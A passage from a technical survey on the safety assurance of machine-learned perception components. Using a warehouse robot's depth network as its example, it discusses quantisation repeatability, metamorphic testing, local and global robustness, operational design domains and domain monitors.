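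This seems to conflict with the results of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, who recommend 8-bit arithmetic because it is more repeatable. With 8-bit arithmetic, their two larger networks each gave bit-identical outputs for 500 images on two generations of Raspberry Pi, although the processors used different instructions.

| Work | Comparison | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rane | 32-bit conversions with the original | 0 of 7,854 images |
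| Rane | 8-bit conversions with the original, where accuracy held | 2.42 to 4.07 percent |
| Shin | One 8-bit network on two processors, same integer routine | 0 of 1,000 images |
| Shin | One 8-bit network on two processors, different routines | 3.5 to 4.2 percent |
| Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | One 8-bit network on two ARM processors | 0 of 500 images for each of two networks |

The disagreement probably arises in the step after the addition. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. The software must then convert the total back to the 8-bit scale. *MLVC* (2026), a study of neural networks for video compression, notes that some programs round to the nearest number, some cut off the remainder, and others shift bits. Some Intel-type processors also cap intermediate totals, which changes the sum itself. One of Shin's disagreeing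 pairs consisted of two ARM processors, so the difference is not simply between ARM chips and others. A developer can therefore rely on 8-bit repeatability only for combinations of processor and software that someone has compared.

Training can reduce the damage from conversion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) trained an image classifier to account for 8-bit rounding. Conversion then changed only 240 of 964,920 decisions, all of them close to the boundary between two categories.

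### When randomness is acceptable

Some components vary on purpose. A language model above temperature zero gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With two options that score 2 and 1, the model picks the better one 73 percent of the time at $T = 1$ and 88 percent of the time at $T = 0.5$.

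Programs draw random choices from a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. LMSYS makes text generated above temperature zero repeatable by giving each request its own seed. But a seed fixes only the random choices, and rounding can still vary. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examined AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules by generating several candidates and ranking them. With the same seed, the top-ranked candidate could differ between types of processor. The study also recompiled the program on a single processor as a baseline, to separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of recompiling.

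A component can legitimately use randomness if every output it might draw is acceptable. For example, two robots that meet at a narrow crossing could block each other indefinitely if each waits exactly two seconds before trying again. If each waits a random time between one and three seconds, one of them soon gets through. The specification can accept any delay in that range and let the delay vary by up to two seconds between runs. The robots then satisfy both conditions of the strict definition.

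A random choice about whether to stop for a worker is much harder to justify. Testers would have to show, for each image, that unacceptable outputs are rare enough. If 3,000 draws on one image are all acceptable, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an unacceptable output on that image is below about 0.1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion draws, all acceptable. It is simpler to keep random choices out of the safety function.

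### Retesting after a change

The ISO/IEC draft also covers changes made to fit a network to particular hardware. If the arithmetic or the surrounding software changes, ISO/IEC say that developers "should" use statistical methods to check that the network still meets the thresholds from its earlier validation. Any such assessment "shall" take into account, where applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of numerical expressions. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a developer could skip the assessment with a good reason, but one who carries it out must account for changes such as a different order of addition where they apply.

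The rule's protection depends on its thresholds, because a limit on lost accuracy can miss changed decisions, as it did for the shifting-error robot. Rane offers a way to look for such changes that takes little computation. Before any conversion, Rane picked the 200 training images on which the original network's two leading options were closest. Each of the 40 versions that changed 0.5 percent or more of decisions on the full test set also changed at least one decision on these images. The 27 exact 32-bit conversions changed no decisions on these images.

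For the robot, the equivalent would be recorded scenes with estimates close to 1.5 metres. Such scenes are good for detecting changes, but testers cannot use them to establish that the other scenes are safe. Rane found that confident decisions changed too in the conversions that badly damaged accuracy, so testers also need scenes with workers well inside the stopping distance.

Even a routine rebuild of a network is worth testing. A converter chooses the scales for 8-bit arithmetic by running a sample of images through the network. Rane converted one network twice without retraining it, using the same procedure but different samples of 256 images, and the two versions disagreed on 3.44 percent of the test images. If a supplier repeats the conversion with a new sample for a minor software release, the release may contain a measurably different component.

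Some networks keep learning in service, so their parameters change without a release. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to assess the robustness of these networks on both the new data and the earlier data, and to record the results. The earlier data matter because a robot that learns mainly from quiet night shifts might get worse at recognising people during the day. The draft bases the frequency of assessments on the risk, but between assessments the robot runs a version that nobody has tested. Redman and colleagues concluded that commercial aviation would at first use only systems that finish learning before they enter service.

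### Hardware faults

A fixed network on a fixed computer can still give different outputs for the same input if the hardware fails. Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a single bit, and the effect depends on which bit it is. If the computer stores a worker's distance of 1.2 metres in single precision, flipping the last bit changes it by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Flipping the first bit of the fraction changes it to 1.7 metres, which is far enough away that the robot does not stop.

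Engineers can detect many of these faults by running the calculation twice and comparing the results. This works best when a healthy machine always produces the same bits, because any difference then points to a fault. A difference is harder to interpret when the two runs use different kinds of processor. Designers of cars and aircraft often want different processors, so that one design flaw cannot disable both. But as Shin points out, such designs assume that the two computers agree, and an 8-bit network on two healthy processors might give different answers for about four images in 100. A robot that stopped at every disagreement would rarely deliver anything. Its designers could instead compare the two distances and allow a tolerance, but they would miss faults whose effect is smaller than that tolerance.

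### Repeatable errors

Redman and colleagues count systemic non-repeatability as a failure in itself. This is reasonable for a safety function, because a test result is poor evidence about a component that might produce a different output for the same input next time. They also doubt claims of repeatability even for a network with fixed parameters, because engineers may not fully understand its internal states. More recent measurements by Rane and by Kasa and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic for a fixed network on a fixed machine, since the outputs repeated exactly. Engineers can check this without understanding the parameters. The doubt is more justified when the processor, number format or batch size changes.

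Repeatability also makes some errors harder to notice. Engineers can average many readings from a noisy distance sensor. Averaging does not help with the constant-error robot, because 1,000 runs on the same image all give the same wrong distance and amount to one test. To find the error, someone has to know the correct distance.

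## What makes an output predetermined

An output is predetermined if people set its acceptable values before testing or deployment. Setting these values in advance is difficult for learned components because developers mostly choose machine learning for tasks where nobody can write down the right output for every input.

"Predetermined" is easily confused with "deterministic". Once training ends, a network's parameters determine its output for every possible image, including images nobody has taken yet. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems unpredictable even though the algorithm itself is deterministic. But the parameters do not determine which outputs are acceptable. For example, the constant-error robot's parameters fix its incorrect output of 1.6 metres for a worker at 1.2 metres before the robot encounters that worker.

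### Requirements that nobody can fully state

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares two requirements for a car. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and meet it with conventional software and suitable sensors, such as radar. They cannot do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because the conditions they can write down fit too few things or too many. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this condition misses someone whose head is hidden behind a van. Practically every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but so is a dog. The terms "leg" and "torso" are also no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

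Salay and Czarnecki call such conditions partial specifications. A partial specification allows one or more outputs for each legal input, whereas a complete one allows exactly one. Under a partial specification, $A(x)$ in the strict definition can therefore contain more than one output. Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification because it covers only its own examples, while even a partial specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs.

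They also estimated how much a missing specification matters under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They counted the recommended methods that engineers could still use, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can understand how the component works. With a specification but a component that nobody can interpret, 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods remain. The second case is relevant to a depth network, because a specification would not make its parameters readable but would let engineers use nearly all of the standard's testing methods. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an international research programme with partners such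 as Airbus and Renault, also lists specifiability as one of seven main challenges for certification.

Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule that if engineers can completely specify a safety requirement and acceptably program it, they must do so instead of using machine learning. Engineers can sometimes make an unclear requirement clear by making it stricter. For example, a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, so engineers don't have to define "pedestrian". The warehouse robot's rule works the same way because it applies to anything nearer than 1.5 metres. This approach causes more unnecessary stops, and it fails where the distinction matters, such as when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

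The same rule would require the robot's developers to justify using a depth network, since a laser scanner can detect obstacles without one. They might answer that a scanner sweeping a single horizontal plane misses a shelf jutting out above that plane.

### The oracle problem

Even when the requirement is clear, a tester needs a test oracle to decide whether a particular output meets it. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes software testing as a search for differences between existing and required behaviour. A tester who does not know the required behaviour cannot find these differences. The survey quotes an older remark that nobody would need to write certain programs if the correct answers were known. Partly for this reason, some people regard machine learning systems as "non-testable".

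That is too pessimistic for the depth network, because the correct distance exists and testers can measure it. They could mount a laser scanner beside the camera and compare its readings with the depth image. If the scanner is accurate to one centimetre and the specification allows an error of ten, they should accept only outputs within nine centimetres of the reading.

A pixel might show part of a worker's sleeve and part of a wall five metres behind it, so measurement alone can't give it a single correct distance. The developers also have to choose a rule before the test, such as counting the nearest surface, which suits a protective stop. Otherwise they could defend whichever distance the network produced.

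People often have to supply the correct answer when instruments cannot. In an example from ISO/IEC TR 5469, two annotators independently mark the lane boundaries in every road image, and a third marks a random 10 percent. Their labelling policy covers questions such as how to treat partly hidden objects. All of this works only for recorded images. In the warehouse, no annotator is present and the robot may have no second sensor, so developers also need requirements that someone can check without knowing the true distance.

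### From exact outputs to fallbacks

Developers can fix an output in advance with requirements of different strengths. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Requirement | Example for the robot | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | Stop for a worker 1.2 metres away | The one right answer |
| Tolerance band | Put that worker between 1.1 and 1.3 metres away | The true distance, within a known error |
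| Required relation | Mirror the depth image when the camera image is mirrored | How a change of input affects the right answer |
| Forbidden output | Never give a negative distance | Which outputs are impossible or too dangerous |
| Mandatory fallback | Stop when the camera signal fails | Whether the triggering condition holds |

Requiring an exact output makes more sense for the stop signal than for the depth image. When a worker is well inside the limit, a stop is the only acceptable output. No depth estimate matches the real distance to the last digit, so an exact requirement would reject almost every good network. The strongest sensible requirement for depth is usually a tolerance band.

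A required relation links the outputs for two or more inputs. Testing against such relations is called metamorphic testing. Salay and Czarnecki write the relation as

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

where $g$ changes the input and $g'$ is the corresponding change to the output. If $g$ flips the camera image from left to right, $g'$ flips the depth image. If $g$ darkens the image, $g'$ should leave the output alone. As the ISO/IEC draft points out, testers can use metamorphic tests without annotated data because they only compare outputs. The relation can also be an inequality. The draft's example is a program that rates how positive a text is. When testers add a positive phrase at the end, the program's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

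Driving the constant-error robot exactly half a metre towards a wall would expose its error, whereas mirroring or darkening an image would not. The correct distance falls by 50 centimetres wherever the robot starts, but this robot reports a fall of 67 centimetres, so the tester can detect the error without measuring the distance to the wall. The test would not catch a robot that adds 40 centimetres to every distance, because the extra 40 centimetres cancel out when the tester subtracts one reading from the other.

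Forbidden outputs are useful because software can check for them while the system runs. Salay and Czarnecki recommend doing this with the partial specification, and intervening when an output violates it. On a level floor, for example, the camera's height and angle determine how far away the floor is at each pixel. Anything standing on the floor is nearer than that, so a greater distance is impossible. This check would catch the constant-error robot, which places the floor a third too far away. It would miss a network that gives the correct distance to the floor but puts a worker's chest at 1.6 metres instead of 1.2, since 1.6 metres is also possible.

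A mandatory fallback can fix the stop signal without any knowledge of the distance. When the camera fails, the robot must stop, whether or not anyone is near. But this requirement leaves the output open whenever the condition does not occur, or occurs and goes undetected. The ISO/IEC draft accepts handing control to an operator as a way of achieving robustness. In that case, assessors can test how accurately the system recognises the circumstances that should trigger the handover. (Which inputs should count as outside the component's specified conditions is a question about the input space.)

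### Four properties in ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC draft groups the behaviour developers might expect from a disturbed network into four properties. Two of them, stability (no change) and sensitivity (limited change), are requirements on how outputs relate to each other.

Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced an output. Testers might use an interpretability technique to colour each pixel of an image according to its effect on the estimated distance to a worker. If the strongest influence came from a yellow line on the floor beside the worker, the testers would have reason to worry even if the distance was right, because the next aisle may have no line. This analysis checks how the network arrived at its output, and it relies on human judgement. According to the draft, it is valid for only one input at a time, and generalising from it amplifies the bias of the people who interpreted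 it.

Reachability concerns sequences in which each output affects the next input. Assessors check whether a system that acts on a network's outputs can reach certain states, such as a robot touching a worker. Suppose the robot moves at one metre per second, takes ten images per second and needs 80 centimetres to brake. If it fails to detect a stationary worker 1.5 metres away, it travels ten centimetres before the next image. Seven misses in a row use up the 70-centimetre margin. Seven errors in 1,000 images could therefore mean seven harmless delays or one collision, and a test that treats the images as independent would not distinguish them.

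The number of possible sequences grows quickly, and the draft notes that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to the state in question. It therefore recommends these tests for reachability only when the network has a small enough range of outputs and testers can run enough sequences. The tests suit the protective stop, which has two outputs, better than the full depth image.

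### Local robustness and the constancy proof

Much of the research on neural networks uses a precise form of stability. A classifier $f$, which assigns each input to a category such as "stop" or "drive", is locally robust at an input $x$ if its output stays the same for every input within some distance $\delta$:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance. For images, this could be the largest change to any pixel, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers have methods for proving local robustness at individual images, but a classifier that was locally robust at every possible input would be useless.

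Redman and colleagues stated that a classifier robust for every input gives every input the same output. The proof is short. Let $a$ be an image of an empty aisle and $b$ an image of the same aisle with a worker 1.2 metres away. Blend the first image gradually into the second:

$$x_k = a + \frac{k}{n}(b - a), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n$$

Each step covers a distance of $\|b - a\|/n$. If the two images are 50 units apart and $\delta$ is 0.5, then 100 steps are enough to keep neighbouring images within $\delta$ of each other. Local robustness at every image then gives

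$$f(a) = f(x_0) = f(x_1) = \dots = f(x_n) = f(b)$$

The robot must therefore make the same decision with and without the worker. Reducing $\delta$ only makes the chain longer.

The same argument works for any connected input space, meaning one that does not split into pieces with gaps between them. Some inputs can be reached from $a$ by a chain of steps, each no longer than $\delta$. Any input within $\delta$ of one of these can also be reached, so a gap of more than $\delta$ would separate the reachable inputs from any others. A connected space has no such gap, so every input can be reached and $f$ is constant on the whole space.

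A real worker can approach the robot a fraction of a millimetre at a time, which produces a chain of ordinary images. The argument therefore holds even if a developer excludes half-transparent workers from $X$ because they never appear in a warehouse. Digital images change in small steps, so their space is not strictly connected, but the chain still works if $\delta$ is large enough to cover those steps. If $\delta$ is smaller than the smallest possible change to an image, every network is locally robust, but only because no other image lies within $\delta$.

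The proof does not apply to a sensitivity requirement on depth. If the depth estimate may change by two centimetres at each step, it can change by two metres over 100 steps, which is enough to distinguish an empty aisle from a blocked one.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by giving the classifier an extra output, "abstain", which they write as $\bot$. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

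$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) = f(x_2) \;\text{ or }\; f(x_1) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; f(x_2) = \bot$$

Every chain from "drive" to "stop" now has to pass through a zone where the system abstains. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and model security, likewise describes global robustness as a margin between classes rather than an infinitely thin boundary.

To build such a classifier, Leino and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast the network's score for each class can change. Suppose "drive" scores 5 and "stop" scores 3, and neither score can change by more than 2 for each unit of distance between images. Within a distance of 0.4, "drive" could fall to 4.2 and "stop" could rise to 3.8, so the decision cannot change. Within a distance of 0.6, "drive" could fall to 3.8 and "stop" could rise to 4.2, so the network abstains.

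Checking half the required distance $\delta$ around each image is enough to ensure that images with different outputs are more than $\delta$ apart. Suppose the network outputs "drive" for $x_1$ and "stop" for $x_2$, and each decision holds for all images within $\delta/2$. If the two images were no more than $\delta$ apart, the image halfway between them would be within $\delta/2$ of both. The network would have to classify that image as both "drive" and "stop", which is impossible.

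The drawback is that the network often abstains. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network classified 85.7 percent of the test images correctly. The network that Leino and colleagues trained classified 77.0 percent correctly if abstentions are ignored. Only 58.4 percent were both correct and guaranteed for every change within a distance of 0.14 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), so the network abstained on 18.6 percent of images for which it had the right category.

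The share of images that are both classified correctly and guaranteed falls as the distance $\delta$ grows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 95.7 percent at $\delta = 0.3$ and 62.8 percent at $\delta = 1.58$.

A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, just as the robot that always stops satisfies a carelessly written safety specification. Leino and colleagues therefore want the network, ideally, to abstain only on inputs unlike any real data. This may be a reasonable aim for photographs of cats and lorries, since few real objects lie halfway between them. The protective stop cannot meet it, because workers do stand 1.5 metres from the robot.

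A robot must also do something when its network abstains, and the obvious choice is to stop. The robot then has only two possible actions again, and a tiny change in the image can still switch between them at the new boundary between "drive" and "abstain". But if the network abstains unless its decision holds for every image within $\delta$, no disturbance of that size can cause the more serious error of driving in a scene where the original network would have stopped. Setting the stopping distance at 1.52 metres to allow for differences between machines has a similar effect.

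### When the right answer changes

A stable output is wrong if the right answer has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) calls this failure excessive invariance and demonstrates it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but excessively invariant networks still classify it as a 3.

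Their most striking test used a network that other researchers had certified by proving that, for 87 percent of the test images, it would give the correct original label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit allows large changes, since a pen stroke with value 1 can fade to 0.6 while a background with value 0 rises to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that altered 100 digits within this limit, and one of them altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then judged what the altered images showed.

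The network gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, as a stable network should. But it agreed with the people on only 63 percent of them, because many now looked like different digits. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the people 12 percent of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it covered images whose correct label had changed.

Training for robustness, even against small changes, made this problem worse. On digits that people read differently after the alteration, a network without such training agreed with them 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five networks designed to resist small changes. Moving and rotating the training digits helped, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the one without robustness training. In 2020, handwritten digits were the only image task on which researchers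 had achieved strong robustness of this kind, so these percentages are weak evidence about cameras in a warehouse. The guarantee that Leino and colleagues gave for colour photographs a year later covered much smaller changes. A distance of 0.14 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by 14 percent of its range, or many values to change by less, which is very unlikely to alter what a photograph shows.

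Harmless and dangerous changes to the robot's input can be about the same size. Take a black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels and measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel by 2 percent of its range, which a person would barely notice, moves the image by about 11.1 units. Suppose instead that a worker reaches around a shelf 1.2 metres away. The hand covers an area of 20 by 40 pixels and changes each by 39 percent of its range, which moves the image by about 11.0 units. If the developers make the stop decision locally robust at a distance of 11.1 so that the brightening does not change it, the hand cannot change it either. If they choose a smaller distance, the guarantee no longer covers the brightening.

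An ideal measure of distance would always place images with the same right answer closer together than images with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task. Anyone who had it could classify a new image without the network by finding the nearest labelled example.

Local robustness can still help to establish a predetermined output, in combination with two other facts:

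$$f(x) \in A(x), \quad f(x') = f(x), \quad A(x') = A(x) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x') \in A(x')$$

A test against a known answer can establish the first condition, that the output for the original image is acceptable. A proof of local robustness establishes the second, that the output stays the same for the changed image. The third, that the acceptable outputs have not changed either, has to be established from knowledge of the warehouse, because neither the test nor the proof can show it. Similarly, the criteria for test data in ISO/IEC TR 5469 include stable results under expected variations that human analysis would assign to the same group or scenario.

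Stability can therefore substitute for a predetermined output only where people know that the right answer stays the same. Engineers can often ensure this by controlling what causes the image to change, rather than how much the pixels change. If they photograph a scene, dim the lights and photograph it again without moving anything, every true distance is the same in both images, however many pixels changed. If someone steps into the scene before the second photograph, the engineers have to measure the distances again.

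## What counts as the input space

The strict definition requires an acceptable output for every input in $X$, so it is of little use until someone specifies which inputs belong to $X$. For the depth network, "the whole input space" could mean every array of numbers that the software accepts, or only the images taken in a warehouse on an ordinary day. A network could meet the requirement on all the warehouse images and still fail on nearly all the arrays.

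### Four meanings

Engineers can mean at least four things by the phrase:

| Meaning | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Every array the network accepts | Coloured static |
| Sensor | Every image the camera can physically produce | A beach at sunset |
| Operating conditions | Every image that can arise within the ODD | A worker lying in an aisle |
| Distribution in operation | The images the robot meets, weighted by how often it meets them | Mostly shelves and empty floor |

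The first is easy to define but enormous. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the photographs in CIFAR-10, has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If each value takes 8 bits, it has 256 possible settings, and the number of different images is

$$256^{3072} = 2^{24576} \approx 10^{7398}$$

For a black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels, the number has about 740,000 digits.

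Almost all of these arrays look like static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If a computer chose every value of the small colour image at random, the chance that at least half were within 10 steps of the value to their left would be less than one in $10^{700}$. Photographs are therefore a tiny share of the space, but there are still far too many to test. Changing each value in one photograph by at most one step gives more than $10^{1465}$ versions, which a person could hardly tell apart.

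Static doesn't show a scene, so nobody can specify the right distances for it. But a loose cable could send static to the network, so the specification needs a fallback for it, such as stopping. The second meaning excludes most static but includes anything the camera might see if someone took the robot outdoors or tipped it over. Safety claims usually concern the third meaning, the images that can arise within the ODD.

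The fourth is a set of probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses it to define the probability that a learned component fails:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the output for $x$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the depth network errs on one dim image in 1,000 and one bright image in 100,000. It then errs on about 2 images in 100,000 in a warehouse where 1 percent of images are dim, and about 21 in 100,000 in one where 20 percent are dim. The network is the same, and both warehouses can lie within the same ODD.

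Pai's main example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a failure on no more than 4 flights in 10,000. The learned component's target is half that rate, assuming an average four-hour flight encounters two such signs. The target therefore depends partly on the airport. A claim about every input doesn't require this assumption, but the set of inputs must be clearly defined.

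### From words to parameters

An ODD usually starts as a phrase, such as "indoor warehouses with normal lighting", that is too vague to check an image against. EASA therefore asks aviation developers for two descriptions. The first, the operational domain, states the conditions for the whole system and corresponds to what car makers call the ODD. The second states the conditions for the learned component in more detail. EASA calls only the second description the ODD, but "component-level domain" is less confusing.

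The component-level domain guides which data developers collect and what the system monitors in service. It can include parameters missing from the system's description, especially sensor effects such as a camera's brightness and contrast or blur from vibration. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A cancer-screening network may receive X-rays from different machines, or from one machine with different settings, so its developers have to state which machines and settings they allow.

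EASA's concept paper sets objectives but leaves the method largely to developers. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a table with one row for each attribute of the domain. They sort attributes into fixed scenery, environmental conditions, moving elements and influences from other parts of the system. Each row gives a value or range and marks it as inside or outside the domain. For the learned component, the row also records how the values are distributed and, where possible, which sensor supplies them. Experts then review the table.

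Kaakai and Adibhatla's *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) likewise starts from the data a component can encounter, whereas car makers usually start from driving scenarios. SAE and EUROCAE are planning a common aviation standard for machine learning, and their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

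### Eight attributes for the robot

A component-level domain for the depth network might look like this, with two attributes from each of the four groups:

| Attribute | In words, for the robot | For the depth network |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Level | Slope of 0 to 2 percent |
| Surfaces | Ordinary goods | Mirrors and clear film excluded |
| Light | Normal lighting | 100 to 1,000 lux |
| Air | Indoor air | Smoke and steam excluded |
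| People | Workers on foot | Standing, crouching or lying down |
| Speed | Up to a slow walk | 0 to 1 metre per second, less in dim light |
| Motion blur | Not mentioned | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Dirt on the lens | Not mentioned | Up to 2 percent of the image covered |

The warehouse manager has no reason to think about blur, but it limits which combinations of speed and light the network can handle. If the robot drives past a standing worker at distance $d$, the worker's image moves across a side camera during the exposure. The blur in pixels is roughly

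$$b = \frac{f\,v\,t}{d}$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ the exposure time and $f$ the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 500 pixels and the camera needs an exposure of 20 milliseconds at 100 lux. At one metre per second, a worker 1.5 metres away is blurred by 6.7 pixels, more than twice the limit. The robot has to slow to 0.45 metres per second to keep the blur within three pixels.

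In brighter light the camera needs proportionally less time, so the robot can drive at full speed from about 222 lux. The constraint is $v \le 0.0045\,L$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the light in lux. EASA allows for such dependencies between ranges. A table that listed speed and light separately would include fast driving in dim light, which the network was not designed to handle.

The component's ranges can also differ from the system's. EASA permits developers to limit the component to the conditions in which it performs well enough, so the network's range may start at 100 lux even though the robot may have to work in corners with only 50. In exceptional cases, developers may make a component's range wider than the system's if that improves performance. For instance, training a network on images at 80 lux might make it more accurate at 100, even if it will never be used below 100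 lux.

### Requirements with conditions attached

Once the conditions have names, developers can write them into the requirements. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, add "under all conditions defined in" a numbered set to this requirement. They argue that performance and robustness belong in one requirement because a performance requirement is incomplete without the conditions under which it must hold.

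Their method starts with a list of things that degrade a camera's image, such as misalignment, ageing electronics, scratches, low light and an unstable power supply. Experts give each factor a few possible states. A scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The experts also record which factors tend to occur together, as scratches and obstructions do. Each feasible combination of states then becomes a set of conditions with its own requirement. (The number of combinations matters for coverage.)

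For the robot, one requirement could be that the network estimates the distance to the nearest surface to within 10 centimetres when the lens is clean. Another could allow an error of 15 centimetres when the lens is lightly scratched, provided that the stopping distance accounts for the larger error. If the network later fails the second requirement, the developers know which condition caused the failure.

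Shahbeigi and colleagues say that the list does not currently include reflections that make an object appear twice. They also exclude factors that only slow the camera or make it drop images, because these do not alter the content of any image. That makes sense for the network, but the robot can hit a worker if too many images in a row go missing, so its designers need a separate requirement for stopping the robot. Their position paper illustrates the method but does not test it on a network.

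### Same parameters, different pixels

Even a complete-looking table does not determine the image. Let $p$ stand for the eight attributes and $u$ for everything else that affects the picture, such as the colour of a jacket or the arrangement of boxes. If $h$ is the process by which a scene becomes an image, the input space is

$$X = \{\,h(p,u) : p \in D,\; u \in U\,\}$$

where $D$ is the set of permitted attribute values. Developers write down $D$ but usually leave $U$ unstated, so "every input in the ODD" is less definite than it sounds.

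Two scenes can have the same eight values, including a light level of 400 lux and a worker 1.2 metres away. In one, the worker's dark jacket stands out against pale boxes. In the other, the worker is in front of dark shelving. The network might estimate 1.25 metres in the first scene and 1.6 in the second, and so the robot would stop only for the first worker. A test of the first scene would count as a test of those eight values, but it would not show how the robot behaves in the second.

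The developers could add the contrast between a person and the background as a ninth attribute, but then the pattern on the jacket or a shadow across the floor might matter too. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a network may receive some attributes only indirectly, such as the weather in an image, but say developers must still include them in the domain and the data. They tried their framework on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which avoids much of this difficulty because its networks compress precalculated data. Stefani et al. (2026) describe a fundamental engineering gap between an ODD that is often "a mere list" and a practical demonstration of its coverage.

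Different scenes can also produce the same image. Suppose someone prints a life-size photograph of an empty aisle on a door 1.2 metres ahead of the robot. A single camera could record almost the same pixels as it would in front of the real aisle. The robot should stop for the door and drive down the aisle, but no network that sees only this image can be right in both cases. Pai's formula assumes that each input has one correct output. For that to hold, the developers have to exclude such pictures from the warehouse or give the robot another kind of sensor.

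### Inside and outside the domain

The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, from out-of-domain robustness, which concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft calls the second kind "out-of-distribution" (OOD) robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare technical terms borrowed from English are part of the recogniser's domain, but Austrian German is not. Developers can still test the recogniser on Austrian speakers without promising that it works for them.

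For the robot, a worker lying on the floor is rare but in-domain, so the network must judge the worker's distance correctly. Smoke is out-of-domain, so the developers may give up on correct distances in smoke, but they still need to decide what the robot does.

The draft combines the third and fourth meanings of input space because it also treats familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions as out-of-domain. If a warehouse adds a night shift and dim images become more common, the change counts as out-of-domain even though each image may still fall within the eight ranges.

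Deliberately misleading inputs are hard to place in either category. ISO/IEC place resistance to them under in-domain robustness because the attacker changes an ordinary input only slightly. But an attacker who can alter the data after it leaves the camera might create an image that no camera would produce, which is in the interface's input space but may not be in the sensor's.

### Domain monitors

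A domain monitor checks during operation whether the inputs still match the conditions the developers specified for the component. EASA expects a system to be able to monitor both the range and distribution of its inputs. A single image can change the range, but a distribution can only be measured over many images. If the specification assumes that 20 percent of images are dim, and 60 percent of the images the robot records over a week are dim, the monitor should report a change even though no single image is unusual.

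The robot can check five of its eight attributes without interpreting the scene. It can measure slope with a tilt sensor, brightness with a light sensor and speed from its wheels. Software can calculate blur from the speed and exposure time, and can detect dirt as marks that stay in place while the rest of the image moves. Mirrors, smoke and people's postures are harder to check. For these, engineers can use a second kind of monitor, which estimates from the image or the network's response whether the input resembles the training data.

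The simplest anomaly detector for a classifier uses the network's confidence. It converts the category scores into probabilities and subtracts the highest probability from 1 to get an anomaly score. If an image has category scores of 5, 1 and 1, the highest probability is 96 percent and the anomaly score is 0.04. If a second image has scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest probability is 51 percent and the anomaly score is 0.49. A threshold of 0.2 would accept the first image and reject the second. This method assumes that the network is less confident about unfamiliar images, which is often false.

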